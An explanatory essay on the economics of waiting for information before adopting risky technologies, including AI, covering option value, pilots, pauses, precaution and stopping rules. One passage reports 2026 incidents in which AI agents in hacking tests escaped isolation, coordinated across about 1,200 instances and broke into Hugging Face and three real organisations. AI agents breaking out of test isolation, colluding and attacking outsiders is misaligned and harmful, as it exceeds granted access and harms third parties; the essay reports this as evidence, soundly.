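The factor (1 − x) appears because news helps only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. If a trial in a tenth of the economy were certain to reveal a harm, it would be worth 6.8, almost as much as waiting for perfect news that comes with time. But if the harm is hard to notice until use is widespread, so that s equals x², a trial in half the economy has only a one-in-four chance of revealing it, and the best share rises to about 88 per cent.

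*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an article for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can identify harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. The advice is sensible, but Gans's formal model does not support it for the running example. With s equal to x, a trial in a tenth of the economy is worth only 3.16, less than the 5 from adopting everywhere. Small experiments are a good choice when they can reveal most of what the planner needs to know. They may reveal a program's effect on exam results, which a ministry can measure in a few hundred schools. They are less likely to reveal the effect on wages, because a few firms using AI will hardly change what other firms pay.

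Environmental economists had noticed the value of partial adoption much earlier. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) cites two papers from 1984, one by Freeman and one by Miller and Lad. Both found that if only development produces information, a planner should develop at least a small part of the land now. Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano consider it more realistic that larger developments reveal more. Felling a few trees, for example, would reveal little about whether logging would wipe out a species.

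They define the testing value as the gain from learning through development as well as with time, rather than with time alone, when the planner makes the best choice in each case. In their model, the planner always develops fully or not at all when news comes only with time, but often develops partially when testing is possible. They find, to their surprise, that testing can be worth more when news is more likely to arrive without it.

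The running example behaves in the same way over part of the range. If no news comes with time, being able to test raises the best value from 5 to 5.22, so the testing value is 0.22. Now add a separate one-half chance that a harm comes to light with time. Without testing, the planner still does best to adopt everywhere, for a value of 5, because waiting is worth only 4.75. With testing, the best choice is to adopt in about 56 per cent of the economy, for a value of 5.44, and the testing value doubles to 0.44. A planner who adopts everywhere cannot use later news at all, whereas a partial trial leaves something to decide, so both kinds of news become useful. (Once the chance of news with time exceeds 5/9, waiting is better than adopting everywhere even without tests, and the testing value begins to fall.)

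Here the possibility of testing makes the planner adopt less. For a planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere, "learning by use" can be a reason to keep it out of part of the economy, even though the phrase can sound like an argument for speed.

The two kinds of learning may also depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only after people have used a technology on a certain scale for a certain time. Asbestos, for example, caused cancers that took decades to appear. Neither waiting without using it nor running a large trial for a year would have revealed them. A planner who suspects a harm of this kind might start a small trial well before anyone needs the answer and watch it for a long time before expanding.

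A regulator can also test a technology before general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse a regulator who can either release an AI system at once or first have it beta tested by a limited group, then release or withdraw it. This implicitly assumes that a small trial can reveal a good deal and that the system can still be withdrawn afterwards. Both are most likely if few people depend on the system by then.

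### Pilots inside firms

A firm's pilot of an AI system resembles a small trial of this kind, but its purpose may instead be to learn how to use AI. In the model in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm can deploy AI throughout its business, run a pilot or wait. Whichever it chooses, it sees in the next period how good AI has become. The pilot brings in no income, but it teaches the firm skills such as choosing tasks that suit AI and checking its output. A pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than the amount it is expected to add to the value of deploying later.

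In Tewari's illustration, full deployment costs 2 and a pilot costs 0.12, in arbitrary units. AI is expected to become 1.8 times as good by the next period. If a system installed today would capture a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting is worth 0.014 and deploying now loses 0.098. If the system would capture four-fifths of the improvement, perhaps because the firm can easily replace the underlying model, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

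Faster progress can also delay full deployment in Tewari's model, because the system a firm installs today may soon be out of date. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner holds back because a better technology could do more damage to society. Firms that delay deployment while AI is improving quickly therefore aren't necessarily worried about harm.

The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI. The model also treats the skills that a pilot builds as known in advance, so its pilots provide no new information. Tewari notes that real pilots would also show whether a use is worthwhile. But a firm mainly wants to know whether AI is profitable for itself, so thousands of successful pilots could teach a planner almost nothing about harms to other people unless somebody measured those harms too.

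### What a pause in 2023 would have taught

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In the passage that Gans quotes, the letter asks laboratories and independent experts to use the time to develop shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. That is mainly a case for building safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo also read the letter as a case for learning, because it says that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive.

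The letter did not ask anyone to stop using existing models. People could have learned a good deal about GPT-4 from six more months of experience with it, including how pupils and programmers used it. They would have learned less about more powerful systems, because nobody would have trained any during the pause. How much people learn from such a pause depends on whether the dangers of the next system are already visible in the current one.

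Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short summary of Gans's argument, concludes that a pause is justified only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them. In the running example, if news about a permanent technology comes only from use, "very worried" means a probability of harm above about 0.446, and the planner should then not adopt the technology at all.

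Even if news does come with time, six months without bad news would lower the probability of disaster only from 20 to about 19.6 per cent by Acemoglu and Lensman's figures. A planner who thought the risk too high in March 2023 would have thought the same in September. A short pause with a fixed end therefore helps with learning only if researchers can answer a specific question in that time. It could still be worthwhile for building safeguards.

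In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that, with hindsight, the call for a pause "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. The second reason is good, since much of that knowledge came from building and using systems that did not exist in 2023. The first reason is weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman's figures imply only about a 3 per cent chance of a disaster between March 2023 and June 2026. A period without a disaster was likely whether or not one was coming later, so it should lower the probability of a later disaster only from 20 to about 17.5 per cent.

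In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

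These break-ins were far less serious than the disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and they do not prove that the 2023 letter was right. The models involved were much more capable than GPT-4, so studying GPT-4 for six months would probably not have revealed this behaviour. Researchers might have used the time to develop better methods of isolating systems during tests, but that again supports the argument for safeguards.

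The incidents complicate the distinction between learning in a laboratory and learning by use. Both companies were testing their models, which is how a planner would hope to discover dangers before release, but the tests harmed outsiders. Testing a capable AI system in a laboratory can therefore carry some of the risks of using it.

News can exist for some time before a planner receives it. Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, so some of the evidence may already have existed when Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June that there had been no significant harm. A planner who treats silence as good news needs to know that companies would have noticed a problem and reported it.

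OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The pause was much shorter than the one proposed in 2023, but it followed a known failure, so the company had something specific to investigate.

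## When expected news does not call for more caution

In the two-period argument, permanent adoption removes a later choice but has no other effect on the future. But many harms accumulate. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and asbestos fibres in people's lungs, so using a technology today also makes it more dangerous to use tomorrow. When economists allowed for this, they found that the irreversibility effect holds only under certain conditions. The prospect of news can even be a reason to take less care now.

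### What counts as better information

To analyze how better news affects decisions, economists use a definition of "better" that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951. One source of information is better than another if adding random errors to the first could reproduce the second. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, attribute these errors to a "garbling machine".

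Suppose a test detects a harmful technology with probability 0.8 and never gives a false alarm. If a clerk suppresses three in every eight alarms at random, the detection probability falls to 0.5. Nobody would therefore prefer the garbled test to the original, whatever their payoffs or attitude to risk.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking, so the theorems about better information don't apply to them. For example, one test might miss half the harmful technologies but never give a false alarm, while another catches every harmful technology but also flags half the harmless ones. In the running example, waiting is worth 4.75 with the first test and 3.5 with the second. If the harm were 100 per period instead of 25, the first test would be useless, because a result with no alarm would still leave a 0.18 probability of harm, which is too high to justify adoption. Waiting would still be worth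 3.5 with the second test.

Blackwell's definition is equivalent to saying that better information spreads the planner's later beliefs more widely around the same average. With no news, the probability of harm in the running example stays at 0.3. The test that misses half of all harms moves it to 0.18 or 1, and perfect news moves it to 0 or 1.

### Epstein's condition

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein used this spreading of beliefs to work out how news affects the first decision. Let a be today's commitment, b the later choice, x the truth about the technology and U the payoff. The planner's beliefs, p, give a probability p(x) to each possible truth. Once the news has arrived, the best expected payoff is:

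j(a, p) = max over b of Σ p(x) U(x, a, b)

Write jₐ for the change in this amount when the planner commits one more unit today. Epstein's result is then:

- If jₐ is concave in p, better information leads the planner to commit less today, or the same amount.
- If jₐ is convex in p, better information leads the planner to commit more, or the same amount.
- If jₐ is neither, the condition gives no answer.

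A concave curve bends downwards, so its average height at two points is below its height midway between them. More informative news spreads the planner's possible later beliefs further apart. If jₐ is concave, this lowers the later payoff the planner can expect from an extra unit of commitment now.

In the running example, suppose the planner permanently adopts the technology in a share a of the economy and can extend it later. If the later probability of harm, p, is below 0.4, the planner will extend the technology to everyone anyway, so adopting one more unit early makes no difference to the second period and jₐ is zero. If p is above 0.4, the planner would like to withdraw that unit but can't, and it adds 10 − 25p, which is negative. Therefore jₐ = min{0, 10 − 25p}. This function is flat up to p = 0.4 and then slopes down, so it is concave, and expecting news is a reason for more caution.

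At a probability of 0.3, jₐ is zero with no news. With perfect news, it averages 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−15) = −4.5, the negative of the quasi-option value.

### Harms that build up

The curve can have a different shape when damage depends on total use over time. Suppose that a risk-neutral planner chooses how much of a pollutant to emit in each of two periods. Emissions of e bring a benefit of 12e − e²/2 in each period. Damage comes at the end and equals x/2 times the square of total emissions. The pollutant is harmless (x = 0) with probability 0.75 and harmful (x = 4) with probability 0.25, so x averages 1. The best plans are:

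| Situation | Emissions now | Emissions later |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 4 | 4 |
| Perfect news, pollutant removable later | 8 | 12 if harmless, −4 if harmful |
| Perfect news, pollutant not removable | 6 | 12 if harmless, 0 if harmful |

Without news, total emissions are 8 whether or not the pollutant is harmful. A planner who will learn whether it is harmful can stop emitting if it is. This lowers total emissions in the case where they do damage, so each unit emitted today does less expected damage. If the planner could also remove some of the pollutant later, at a cost given by the same formula, emissions today would double.

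Irreversibility still calls for more caution, as Arrow and Fisher described. When removal is impossible, the planner emits 6 today instead of 8. But this is 50 per cent more than a planner who expects no news would emit.

According to Gollier and colleagues, Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont noticed in 1984 that the effect can reverse when today's decision directly affects later welfare. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's two conditions. The example above shows how this can happen. As the expected harm rises, the planner cuts later emissions further, which limits the damage from an extra unit emitted today and makes jₐ bend upwards. Once later emissions reach zero, no further cuts are possible and the curve turns sharply downwards, so it is neither concave nor convex.

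Graham-Tomasi explains that a more flexible position makes information more valuable but also has a cost, and that the irreversibility effect holds only if the gain exceeds the cost. He proves that the gain exceeds the cost for a class of resource problems, but not for decisions in general.

### Risk aversion and prudence

The planner in the pollution example is risk neutral. Gollier, Jullien and Treich, whose question about two economies with different scientific prospects came up earlier, studied people who dislike risk. In their model, people consume c₁ of a good now and c₂ later, and the good may turn out to be toxic. A share δ of the first period's consumption is still toxic in the second, and x is the damage per unit. Welfare is:

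u(c₁) + v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))

Here u and v measure how much people value consumption in each period. The damage reduces later consumption, and people may learn more about x before choosing c₂.

Expecting news has two opposing effects on current consumption. People who will know more can adapt their later consumption to the danger, so on average they expect to be better off, worry less about the future and consume more now. But they will also consume much more after good news than after bad, which makes their later exposure to the risk more uncertain today. People who respond to an uncertain future by saving will then consume less now.

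The strength of each effect depends on the shape of v, where v′, v″ and v‴ are its first, second and third derivatives:

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly somebody dislikes a gamble.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly somebody saves when future income becomes riskier.

A person can be risk averse without being prudent. If v is quadratic, for example, v‴ is zero, so the person would pay to avoid a gamble but would not save more because of one.

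Gollier and colleagues find that better information reduces consumption today only if prudence, P, is greater than twice risk aversion, A. A common choice for v is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Its first three derivatives are c^(−γ), −γc^(−γ−1) and γ(γ+1)c^(−γ−2), so A is γ/c and P is (γ+1)/c. P is therefore greater than 2A if γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. At γ = 1, where v is the logarithm of consumption, the two effects cancel.

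In their simulations, news shifts the probability of the worse of two damage levels from 50 per cent to as much as 70 or as little as 30. With γ = 0.5, the prospect of the most informative news lowers consumption today from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 if people also cannot reduce the toxic stock faster than it decays. With γ = 1, expected news affects consumption only when this limit binds, and then lowers it. With γ = 2, expected news raises consumption if there is no limit, but has no consistent effect if there is one.

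A γ below 1 is enough to determine whether better news calls for restraint only if v belongs to a particular family of functions, which includes the power and logarithmic ones. For any other v, better news calls for restraint in some cases and the opposite in others. The condition on prudence is reliable again if the risk is small or if there are only two possible levels of damage.

A person with γ = 1 would be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would either double or halve their income for life. People with a lower γ would accept the toss. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (1997), Barsky, Juster, Kimball and Shapiro reported answers to similar questions from more than 11,000 Americans, mostly in their fifties. Only about 13 per cent said they would take a job with an even chance of doubling or halving their income.

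Gollier and colleagues cited estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova narrowed this range in *Relative Risk Aversion* (2022), which combined 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they found an average of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. In this model, the prospect of learning favours restraint only if γ is below 1, so it probably has little effect or favours consuming more now, unless the damage is also hard to reverse.

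Many climate models use γ = 1. Gollier and colleagues suggest that this may be why future learning hardly affects the best policy today in several of them. If so, the result comes from a choice about the shape of v and is weak evidence about the climate.

### Are the exceptions special?

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the effect against these results. They argue that economists had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones. When jₐ is concave, every improvement in information favours restraint. When it isn't, a particular improvement may still favour restraint, and a planner usually faces only one. They are right, but this shows only that the effect may hold when jₐ isn't concave, so anyone who relies on it has to check whether it does.

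Narain and colleagues also re-examined the best-known counterexamples. In Freixas and Laffont's example, the benefit in one of two possible states rises and falls in waves as the level of use increases. When Narain and colleagues replaced the later waves with a straight line, the irreversibility effect returned. They reasonably doubt that many real benefits follow a wave.

Another counterexample is Epstein's firm, which has to buy machines before it knows the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting news leads the firm to buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't. Narain and colleagues argue that both responses preserve flexibility, because they move the firm towards the stock of machines that gives it the widest range of possible output. This seems right for the firm, but if flexibility sometimes means buying more, a planner can't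 tell from the advice to "keep your options open" whether to adopt a technology slowly.

The exception they accept arises when a person decides how much to save before learning what return the savings will earn. Expecting this news reduces early saving, and so leaves fewer options open, if the person strongly prefers steady consumption from year to year. Economists say such a person has a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. In simulations that separate this preference from risk aversion, the irreversibility effect fails only when the elasticity is below 1. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, also finds that a low elasticity makes the effect fail.

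Narain and colleagues call this "somewhat of a special case". That is doubtful, at least for saving. In *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2015), Havranek combined 2,735 estimates of the elasticity. After correcting for selective reporting, he found an average of only 0.3 to 0.4 even in studies of people who own financial assets. The emissions example also counts against their defence, because news increases emissions even though the benefits contain no waves and the planner simply adds them up over time.

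Salanié and Treich reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Narain and colleagues. They identified the full set of payoff functions for which better information always has the same effect on today's decision, and the set is small. For most payoff functions, the effect depends on the details of the beliefs and the news. They also explained why the intuition about flexibility can mislead. A planner who will be well informed expects to make fewer mistakes, and can therefore accept a choice today that would make mistakes more harmful.

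Salanié and Treich also found that the classic result depends on treating irreversibility as absolute. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, nobody can replant a felled forest at any price. Salanié and Treich replaced this limit with costs that rise smoothly. Whether expected news justifies felling less today then depends on how quickly those costs accelerate, and if they are quadratic, the news makes no difference. This matters because most technologies can be withdrawn, but doing so is costly. In the running example, partial irreversibility still favours waiting if it is high enough, but that example has only two outcomes and linear payoffs.

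### Precaution can be irreversible too

The disagreement has mattered most in practice in climate policy, where precaution itself often requires a permanent investment. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed how the prospect of learning affects the conflict between avoiding lasting damage and avoiding sunk costs, which also arises in Saphores and Carr's model.

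The running example's harm can illustrate both. Suppose a factory is already operating, and with probability 0.3 its fumes do 25 of harm in each of two periods. Filters cost 12 and stop all later harm. Installing them now prevents an expected 15 of harm, for a net gain of 3. If perfect news will arrive before the second period, the regulator can wait and install filters only if the fumes prove harmful, which is worth 0.3 × (25 − 12) = 3.9. The prospect of news therefore leads the regulator to postpone filters that it should otherwise install at once.

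Suppose some of the second period's harm would come from exposure in the first, so filters installed later cannot prevent it. If that share is more than 12 per cent, the regulator should install the filters now. The same is true if no harm carries over but unneeded filters can be sold for at least 11 per cent of their cost. Since such small changes can reverse the answer, it isn't surprising that detailed studies have disagreed.

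In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph added learning to an existing empirical model of global warming. They found that, for most values of the model's inputs, expecting better information should lower current efforts to cut emissions.

In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), Pindyck gives a reason for his finding that uncertainty can favour delay. Adopting a policy commits society to a large cost at once, while waiting another month adds only a month's emissions.

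In two papers, Anthony Fisher and Urvashi Narain reached different conclusions about which irreversibility matters more, sunk equipment or the lasting stock of greenhouse gases. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming* (Narain and Fisher, 1999), the stock of gases had the stronger effect on emissions. In *Global Warming, Endogenous Risk, and Irreversibility* (Fisher and Narain, 2003), they studied how much to invest in cutting emissions during the first of two periods. They found that sunk equipment lowered the best amount to invest and the lasting stock of gases raised it, with sunk equipment having the stronger effect.

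The 2003 paper is better evidence about waiting for news, because nobody in the 1999 model can act on new information. A catastrophe in that model permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero, leaving nothing to decide afterward. The 2003 paper also let the risk of damage depend on the stock of gases, which people control through their emissions. This increased the best level of early investment, regardless of how much of the equipment's cost could be recovered or how long the gases lasted.

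Investments in polluting equipment are also hard to reverse, which complicates the case for delay. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2019) examines such investments, including coal-fired power stations. A company that expects strict emission limits has a reason not to build a station it may later have to close, and this increases emission cuts in the short term. Postponing climate policy saves money on clean equipment that may prove unnecessary, but it may also encourage people to build dirty equipment that they will later abandon.

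Cutting emissions might also produce information. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2015) conclude that sceptics who doubt that people cause global warming have a reason to cut emissions, and in some cases a stronger one than people who are already convinced. If emissions fall and the climate responds, the sceptics learn something about the cause. Raising emissions would be informative too, but would be harder to undo. The chance to learn is then a reason to take precautions early, but only if the climate responds clearly and soon enough for the information to be useful.

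The argument from sunk costs is weaker when the decision is whether to adopt something new. An education ministry that keeps language models out of schools for two years forgoes their benefits, but it does not have to buy equipment that it may later write off, and it can usually lift the restriction. Sunk costs matter more when a technology is already widely used and making it safer means rebuilding it.

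### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, and for a really new technology nobody may have a good reason to choose 0.3 over 0.1. Economists often call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. The objection is serious, but a planner doesn't always need an exact probability. In the running example, waiting for perfect news is better than adopting now at any probability of harm above 0.25, so a planner who is confident only that the probability is above 0.25 knows enough to wait.

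If the plausible range includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold, attitudes to ambiguity matter. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one whose mixture they don't know. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. Under their rule, a decision maker evaluates each option at the probability in the plausible range that is least favourable to it, then chooses the option with the best result.

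Suppose the planner can say only that the probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.3. At the midpoint of 0.2, adopting now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8, so a planner who used the midpoint would adopt. A planner who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule judges each option at its least favourable probability, which is 0.3 for both. At that probability, adopting is worth 5 and waiting is worth 7, so this planner would wait.

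The rule works less well as the planner's ignorance grows. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the worst case is that the technology is certainly harmful. A quiet year can't change a probability of 1, since somebody who is certain of the harm will conclude only that it hasn't appeared yet. The worst case therefore stays the same after any number of quiet years, and the planner never adopts, for a reason unrelated to waiting for information. The rule can also favour adopting quickly. If the technology is a treatment for a disease whose future spread is unknown, the worst case may be that the treatment arrives late.

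Even under ambiguity, the planner is assumed to be able to list what might happen. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because the usual alternatives were poisonous or flammable. Nobody had thought of damage to the ozone layer, so nobody had given it even a low probability. A calculation of quasi-option value averages over the outcomes on the planner's list, so it leaves out the value of being able to respond to anything else.

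In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2013) model people who know that their picture of the world may be incomplete. These people cannot assign a probability to an event they haven't imagined, but they can learn from experience that some kinds of decision tend to bring nasty surprises. Grant and Quiggin interpret the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for these decisions, which is to avoid options open to unfavourable surprises.

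This is probably the best reply to the objection about missing probabilities, because it relies on a record that people can examine. Regulators could compare how often chemicals that persist in the environment and chemicals that break down quickly have caused harms that nobody predicted. They would still have to decide which past technologies resemble the new one, and count pleasant surprises as well as unpleasant ones. The rule is easiest to apply when people have used the alternative to a new technology for a long time. It would have been less useful in 1930, when the familiar refrigerants were known to kill people.

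## What waiting costs and when it should end

Holding CFCs back for years in case of an unknown harm would have meant more deaths from the older refrigerants. Most delays do some harm, so a planner who waits for information also needs to know when to stop. The two-period model can't show when to stop, because it allows a delay of only one period. If the technology could be used for many years, the planner can ask each year whether waiting another year is worthwhile.

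### A stopping rule

Under Bernanke's rule, applied one year at a time, the planner should wait another year only if the expected loss avoided by waiting is greater than the net benefit given up that year. The expected loss avoided is the chance that the year's news reveals a harm, multiplied by the permanent loss avoided by finding it before adoption.

Suppose the benefit and harm in the running example continue every year forever, and adoption is permanent. If the technology is harmful, there is a chance h each year of finding out, whether or not anyone is using it. There are no false alarms. A harmful technology loses 15 a year, and at a discount rate r, losing 15 every year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 15/r today. At 5 per cent that is 300. The planner should wait as long as:

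p × h × 15/r > 10 − 25p

With h at 10 per cent and r at 5 per cent, the left side starts at 0.3 × 0.1 × 300 = 9 and the right side at 2.5, so waiting is worthwhile. Each year without bad news lowers p, which reduces the left side and raises the right. The left side is still larger after six such years, at 5.6 against 5.4, but after seven it is smaller, at 5.1 against 5.7. The planner should therefore adopt after about seven years without bad news.

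At that point there is still a 17 per cent chance that the technology is harmful. The planner adopts it anyway, because another year of waiting would cost more than it could be expected to save. The following table gives the number of quiet years after which the planner should adopt:

| Yearly chance of detecting a real harm | r = 5% | r = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 16 |
| 10% | 7 | 13 |
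| 20% | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A lower discount rate lengthens the wait because it makes a permanent loss count for more. The wait is longest when h is fairly low, so that news comes fairly slowly. If news is very informative, the planner soon knows enough to decide, and if it is very uninformative, the planner learns too little in a year to justify the delay. With h at 1 per cent and r at 5 per cent, the left side is only 0.9 at the start, so the planner should adopt immediately.

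In this example, waiting is worthwhile at the start only if h is more than five-ninths of r, or about 2.8 per cent a year when the discount rate is 5 per cent. If no informative news is coming, h is zero and so is the left side. This argument then gives a planner who would adopt on present evidence no reason to delay, however bad or permanent the possible harm.

Waiting too long can be worse than not waiting at all. With h at 10 per cent and r at 5 per cent, adopting at once is worth 52.5 and waiting up to seven years is worth about 72. Waiting 20 years and then adopting if no harm has appeared is worth 51.

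A planner who might be able to withdraw a harmful technology should multiply the left side by η. The rule also depends on news arriving at a steady rate. If a trial will give a definite answer in five years and nothing before then, a planner who looks only one year ahead would wrongly conclude that waiting is pointless. Waiting all five years is worth about 115.

### Deaths during the delay

The benefit forgone during a delay can include lives. If the technology is a medicine, some people it would have saved will die during the delay, and the right side of the rule has to include those deaths.

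In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. By the end of 1961, doctors in other countries had linked it to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. Waiting did little harm because other sedatives were available, and information came quickly because people elsewhere were taking the drug.

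Other delays have produced much less information. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, which shortened approval times. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under this system was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the harm from drugs approved under the system and later withdrawn was about 56,000 years. The comparison is rough because the benefit is an economic value converted into years of life. But nobody learns much about a drug while its application waits for a reviewer, so it's plausible that cutting this kind of delay did more good than harm.

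Information can also keep arriving after it has stopped being useful for the decision. *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) combined trials of a drug given after a heart attack to dissolve blood clots. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients were enough to show that the drug reduced deaths. Another 25 trials, with more than 34,000 patients, hardly changed the estimated benefit, yet the treatment became standard only in the late 1980s. It's easier to see in hindsight that the early evidence was enough, and doctors had reason to worry about bleeding. Still, many patients died while researchers made an already convincing estimate more precise.

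In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) used a real-options model to study the delay of Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to provide vitamin A. They estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade, and that the perceived costs of the rice would have to be about $199 million a year or more to justify the delay. Critics reply that breeders didn't yet have varieties that grew well enough for farmers. If so, regulation caused only some of the loss.

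The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat compared the usual 2.5 per cent tolerance for approving an ineffective drug with the tolerance that would benefit patients most. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, the best tolerance was about 24 to 28 per cent, so the usual standard can delay drugs too long. For prostate cancer, the best tolerance was below 1.5 per cent, so the same standard can approve drugs too soon.

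### Sunstein's objection to precaution

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that strong forms of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. For example, both approving a drug and delaying it can lead to deaths, so a principle that forbids creating risks seems to forbid both.

He criticizes a broader principle than the one in the Rio Declaration. The World Charter for Nature of 1982 suggested that activities should not proceed while people don't fully understand their possible harms. The Wingspread statement of 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong version of the precautionary principle isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage.

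Sunstein explains why the principle nevertheless seems useful. People mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, so a new drug's side effects may seem worse than the deaths it would have prevented. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the wider effects of regulation. Because these habits hide some of the risks, the principle appears to recommend one course.

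The objection works against a rule that forbids any risk, but the argument about waiting doesn't need such a rule. A planner can compare the value of keeping each option open with the cost of doing so. Suppose a drug has the payoffs of the running example, with h at 10 per cent and r at 5 per cent. If approval is permanent, waiting a year saves an expected 9 and costs 2.5, so the regulator should wait. If withdrawal would succeed four times in five, η is 0.2 and waiting saves only 1.8, so the regulator should approve the drug and monitor it. The strong precautionary principle would forbid both waiting and approval in both cases. The comparison can also include the sunk costs of precaution itself.

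Part of Sunstein's criticism still applies, because the biases he describes can distort the estimates used in the comparison. A planner who thinks only about side effects may overestimate p and leave some of the prevented deaths out of b. But writing the estimates down at least lets other people challenge them.

### Time to learn and time to reduce the harm

So far, the planner has used the delay only to learn, but a delay can also give people time to build safeguards, like the retaining wall in the tree example. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest extending their model so that a dangerous technology can become safe at some rate, which stays the same or falls as its use spreads.

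In the running example, let m be the chance each year that safety work turns a harmful technology into a harmless one. Suppose this work helps only if it is finished before adoption. If no news is coming, the planner should wait another year when:

p × m × 25/r > 10 − 25p

The multiplier is 25 instead of the earlier 15 because fixing a harm turns a loss of 15 a year into a gain of 10, while discovering it only lets the planner avoid the loss by never adopting. With r at 5 per cent and p at 0.3, a 2 per cent yearly chance of a fix makes the left side 3, which is enough to justify waiting at first, whereas a 2 per cent yearly chance of discovery would not be enough.

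If engineers could add the safeguard just as well after adoption, however, there would be no reason to delay for it.

The evidence that should end the wait also depends on the reason for waiting. A planner who is waiting to learn should stop when further information is no longer worth the delay, and one who is waiting for safeguards should stop when they are good enough or progress on them has slowed. A proposal for delay that mixes the two reasons can be hard to evaluate, because a lack of bad news is weak evidence about whether the safety work is succeeding.

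### Delay and the long-term future

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss a century from now counts for less than 1 per cent of the same loss today. Philosophers who think that people's welfare should count equally whenever they live reject this kind of discounting, which greatly affects how long a delay they would accept.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed. If humanity could eventually settle other star systems, every year of delay still wastes resources that could have supported new lives. He estimates the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives per second, even counting only biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last only years or decades. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten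 million years.

If the future will last a billion years and every year is equally valuable, ten million years is 1 per cent of it, and so is one percentage point of survival. This depends on two assumptions:

- Later years count as much as earlier ones. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a one-point reduction in risk would be worth a delay of only about one year. (Bostrom thinks that his general conclusion could survive some discounting.)
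- Humanity is safe while it waits. If other dangers brought a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would use up the whole percentage point.

A very long future doesn't always justify a very long wait. If the running example lasts a billion years without discounting and h is 10 per cent, the planner should adopt after about 170 quiet years. The stakes are enormous, but each quiet year reduces the odds of harm by a tenth, so the remaining risk is tiny by then. This assumes that every harm has the same yearly chance of coming to light. Waiting doesn't reduce the probability of harms that it can't reveal.

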